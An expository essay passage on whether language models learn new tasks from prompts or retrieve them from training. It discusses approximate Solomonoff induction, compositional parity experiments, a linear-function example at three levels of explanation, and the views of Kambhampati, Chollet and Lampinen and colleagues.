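Even a task with a positive prior probability may not be available to a real model. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors that approximate the Bayesian ideal. Suppose a task has a prior probability of one in a million and always produces the same sequence, whose opening almost no other task produces. After this opening, an approximate predictor could make 50/50 predictions for the next 10,000 bits. Because the opening is so rare, this would add at most about 0.01 bits to the predictor's average loss across tasks. But on the rare task itself, each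 of these predictions would add a squared error of 0.5, for a total of 5,000. The ideal predictor's total would be at most about 14.

Li and Teng prove that errors of this size are possible, but that the average error across tasks is small if common tasks count for more. Real models may do much better on rare tasks than this worst case. Still, the result shows that a model can be nearly ideal on average and still be unable to do a task that has nonzero probability under the ideal predictor's prior, so nonzero probability isn't enough for the model to retrieve the task.

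### Pretraining that covers almost everything

A more practical objection is that language models' pretraining data are so broad that no task is clearly new. Web text contains invented languages, fictional laws, puzzles with redefined symbols and a lot of ordinary arithmetic. Experimenters can rarely show that nothing like their task was in the data.

Familiar steps can also combine into an enormous number of tasks. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider tasks with T steps and D possible operations at each step, so there are Dᵀ tasks. They prove that a suitable learner can handle nearly all of these after training on about D ln(100DT) tasks drawn at random, because it only has to see each operation at each step, not every combination. A random task misses a particular operation at a particular step with probability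 1 − 1/D. The probability that D ln(100DT) tasks all miss it is at most 1/(100DT). There are DT pairs of operation and step, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 1%.

They tested this with transformers on a version of parity. Each task has a secret set of positions in a string of zeros and ones, and the network must infer these positions from demonstrations and predict whether they contain an odd number of ones. With strings of 15 digits and seven secret positions, there are 6,435 tasks. After training on about 122 of them, the network was over 95% accurate on the rest.

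This worked only when the demonstrations and answers included the intermediate steps, which give the running result after each secret position. In a smaller problem with 45 tasks, networks that had to answer in one step did only slightly better than chance on new tasks, however many they had trained on. Whether a task counts as a combination of known steps therefore depends on whether the model can take those steps one at a time.

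The choice of training tasks mattered too. With ten digits and three secret positions, Abedsoltan and colleagues left out from training every task that used both the fourth and the sixth digit. The network got 96.2% on those tasks. When they instead left out every task whose second secret position was the fifth digit, it got 45.6%, no better than guessing. The network could combine digits it had seen only in separate tasks, as long as each digit had appeared at the same step in training.

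The 6,435 tasks all consist of familiar operations, but the network had to get the combination from the prompt, and specifying one of the 6,435 takes nearly 13 bits. Abedsoltan and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the secret position for each step from the network's activations with 91% to 100% accuracy. The network apparently used the demonstrations to identify each operation and then carried it out. This is retrieval of the operations, but the weights needn't contain an entry for the whole task.

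Tong and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a task with a prior of zero, where more demonstrations can't help a model select the task as a whole. In one experiment, they gave Llama 3.2 3B extra training on six-digit addition and then asked it to do seven-digit addition by following a plan. One plan used operations they had trained the model on, such as six-digit addition and multiplying by ten. The other required seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, and the model did worse with that plan than with no plan.

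The researchers gave the model both plans and didn't study how a model might find a good one, which is an important part of the problem. When the user supplies the plan, the new combination comes from the prompt. But if the model finds the plan itself, the combination could come from a stored plan or from a search for one that fits the demonstrations, and telling which would take another experiment.

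Broad coverage is therefore a serious obstacle to testing whether a model has learned a task, but it doesn't make the distinction between learning and retrieval meaningless. Quoting a sentence is different from composing one, even though nobody can be certain that a given sentence has never appeared before. A task can also be new when its parts are familiar, just as a new English sentence uses the same 26 letters as every other.

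### One linear function at three levels

Much of the disagreement comes from asking whether a model "already had" a solution without specifying which part of the solution is meant. Suppose a network has been trained on linear functions of two variables, each with freshly drawn coefficients. Its prompt shows that the input (1, 0) gives 2.6 and that (0, 1) gives −1.3. For the input (2, 1), it outputs 2 × 2.6 − 1.3 = 3.9.

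The particular task is the function with coefficients 2.6 and −1.3. The network learned this task, since the coefficients came from the prompt and the same weights would have worked just as well with any other pair in the training range.

The task family is the set of linear functions, but two demonstrations can't show that a function is linear. For example, 2.6*x*₁ − 1.3*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂ fits them both and gives 5.9 for the new input. The network answered 3.9 because all its training functions were linear, so the restriction to linear functions is a part of the solution that came from the weights.

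The learning procedure is whatever calculation turns demonstrations into coefficients. That calculation also comes from the weights, and the network would apply it to any prompt.

The answer to whether the network learned or retrieved therefore differs at each level, without contradiction. It can also differ between networks at the same level.

| Case | Particular task | Family | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
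| Network trained on a few linear functions | Weights, with the prompt selecting it | Weights | Weights |
| Network trained on freshly drawn linear functions | Prompt | Weights | Weights |
| Network trained on straight lines and cosine waves | Prompt | Weights, with the prompt selecting it | Weights |
| Language model shown several related tasks in turn | Prompt | Partly the prompt | Weights |

The last row refers to experiments by Coda-Forno and others, which Lampinen and colleagues describe. When a prompt contained a series of related tasks, language models learned the later ones faster. For example, if the first five tasks were lines with slopes near 3, a model could come to expect a slope near 3 in the sixth. It would then also have learned something about the family from the prompt.

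Even when a prompt supplies a procedure, such as an unfamiliar method for fitting a line, the model needs a stored procedure for following it. The claim that all learning is retrieval seems plausible because learning always starts with some procedure already in place, but this doesn't imply that the results of using that procedure were stored too.

### Language models as approximate retrievers

Some researchers who call language models retrievers make a narrower claim that experiments can test. Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning, argued in 2024 that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval". They can't look up stored text exactly, as a database does, so they reconstruct something similar to what they have seen. In his view, people easily mistake this for reasoning.

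Kambhampati's main evidence came from puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of them, but almost none when the objects and actions were renamed with unrelated words. A conventional planning program does equally well with any names, so this is good evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar wording. Later in 2024, Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved nearly all the ordinary puzzles and about half of the renamed ones, so GPT-4's near-total failure on renamed puzzles was not common to all models. The group saw this as a possible move from approximate retrieval towards approximate reasoning.

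François Chollet held a similar view. He described a language model as a store of small programs and the prompt as a key that fetches one of them. He thought such a model could not assemble a new program when none of the stored ones fitted. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 scored well on the first ARC benchmark, he wrote that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He suggested that it did this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, which let it recombine what it had stored. He still thought that earlier models had mostly fetched stored programs.

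This version of the retrieval view is falsifiable, unlike the claim that all learning is selection. It predicts that models will fail at tasks that require combining parts in a new way, even if they can handle each part separately. It has become hard to defend as a description of the leading models, given their high scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Practice on similar games may have helped, but that wouldn't mean the models had stored the solution to each new game.

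### A single spectrum

Lampinen and colleagues do nearly the opposite and apply the term "in-context learning" very widely. They count any case in which earlier material in a sequence helps a model predict later material, provided the model acquired this ability by training on many sequences. This definition covers few-shot prompting, but also following an instruction, working out what a pronoun refers to, and using a mention of a river to tell which sense of "bank" a writer means.

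They acknowledge that such a broad definition may seem to make the term meaningless. They defend it by starting with a model that reads a truly novel definition and uses it to answer questions correctly. Most people would agree that this model has learned something. They think it is a small step from this to a model that reads about unfamiliar people and works out which of them "she" refers to. In both cases, the model has picked up a fact that it couldn't have had before.

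The defence works less well for "bank". The model already learned both senses in training, so the context only determines which one applies, which takes at most one bit of information. A novel definition can supply many more bits. The two examples lie at different points on the same spectrum, and "retrieval" and "learning" are meant to describe that difference.

Lampinen and colleagues keep the distinction between learning a truly new task and recovering one from training. They want researchers to test whether models can learn new tasks, and they think models often recover old ones instead. They cite the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that example problems without solutions can improve a model's answers. For common kinds of problem, such as school mathematics, the examples may just prompt the model to use a skill it already has. They add that unsolved examples might also help with a new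 task if training had left few plausible possibilities for what the task could be.

They also propose testing how flexibly a model can use what it has learned. In their example, a language model inferred a function from examples and then applied it to other kinds of input. One could ask a model to extend a rule about whole numbers to fractions, letters or the stops on an underground line, or to write the rule as code. A model that had only copied from similar demonstrations would probably fail, but one that had retrieved a familiar rule might do very well. The test therefore measures how well the model understands the rule more than where the rule came from.

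Lampinen and colleagues regard the line between learning within a context and across contexts as somewhat arbitrary. An ideal system might adapt continually to one long stream of data, with no separate stages of training and use. In current models, though, the two kinds of learning rely on different mechanisms. Lampinen and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers generalised differently from information in the prompt than from information in the weights.
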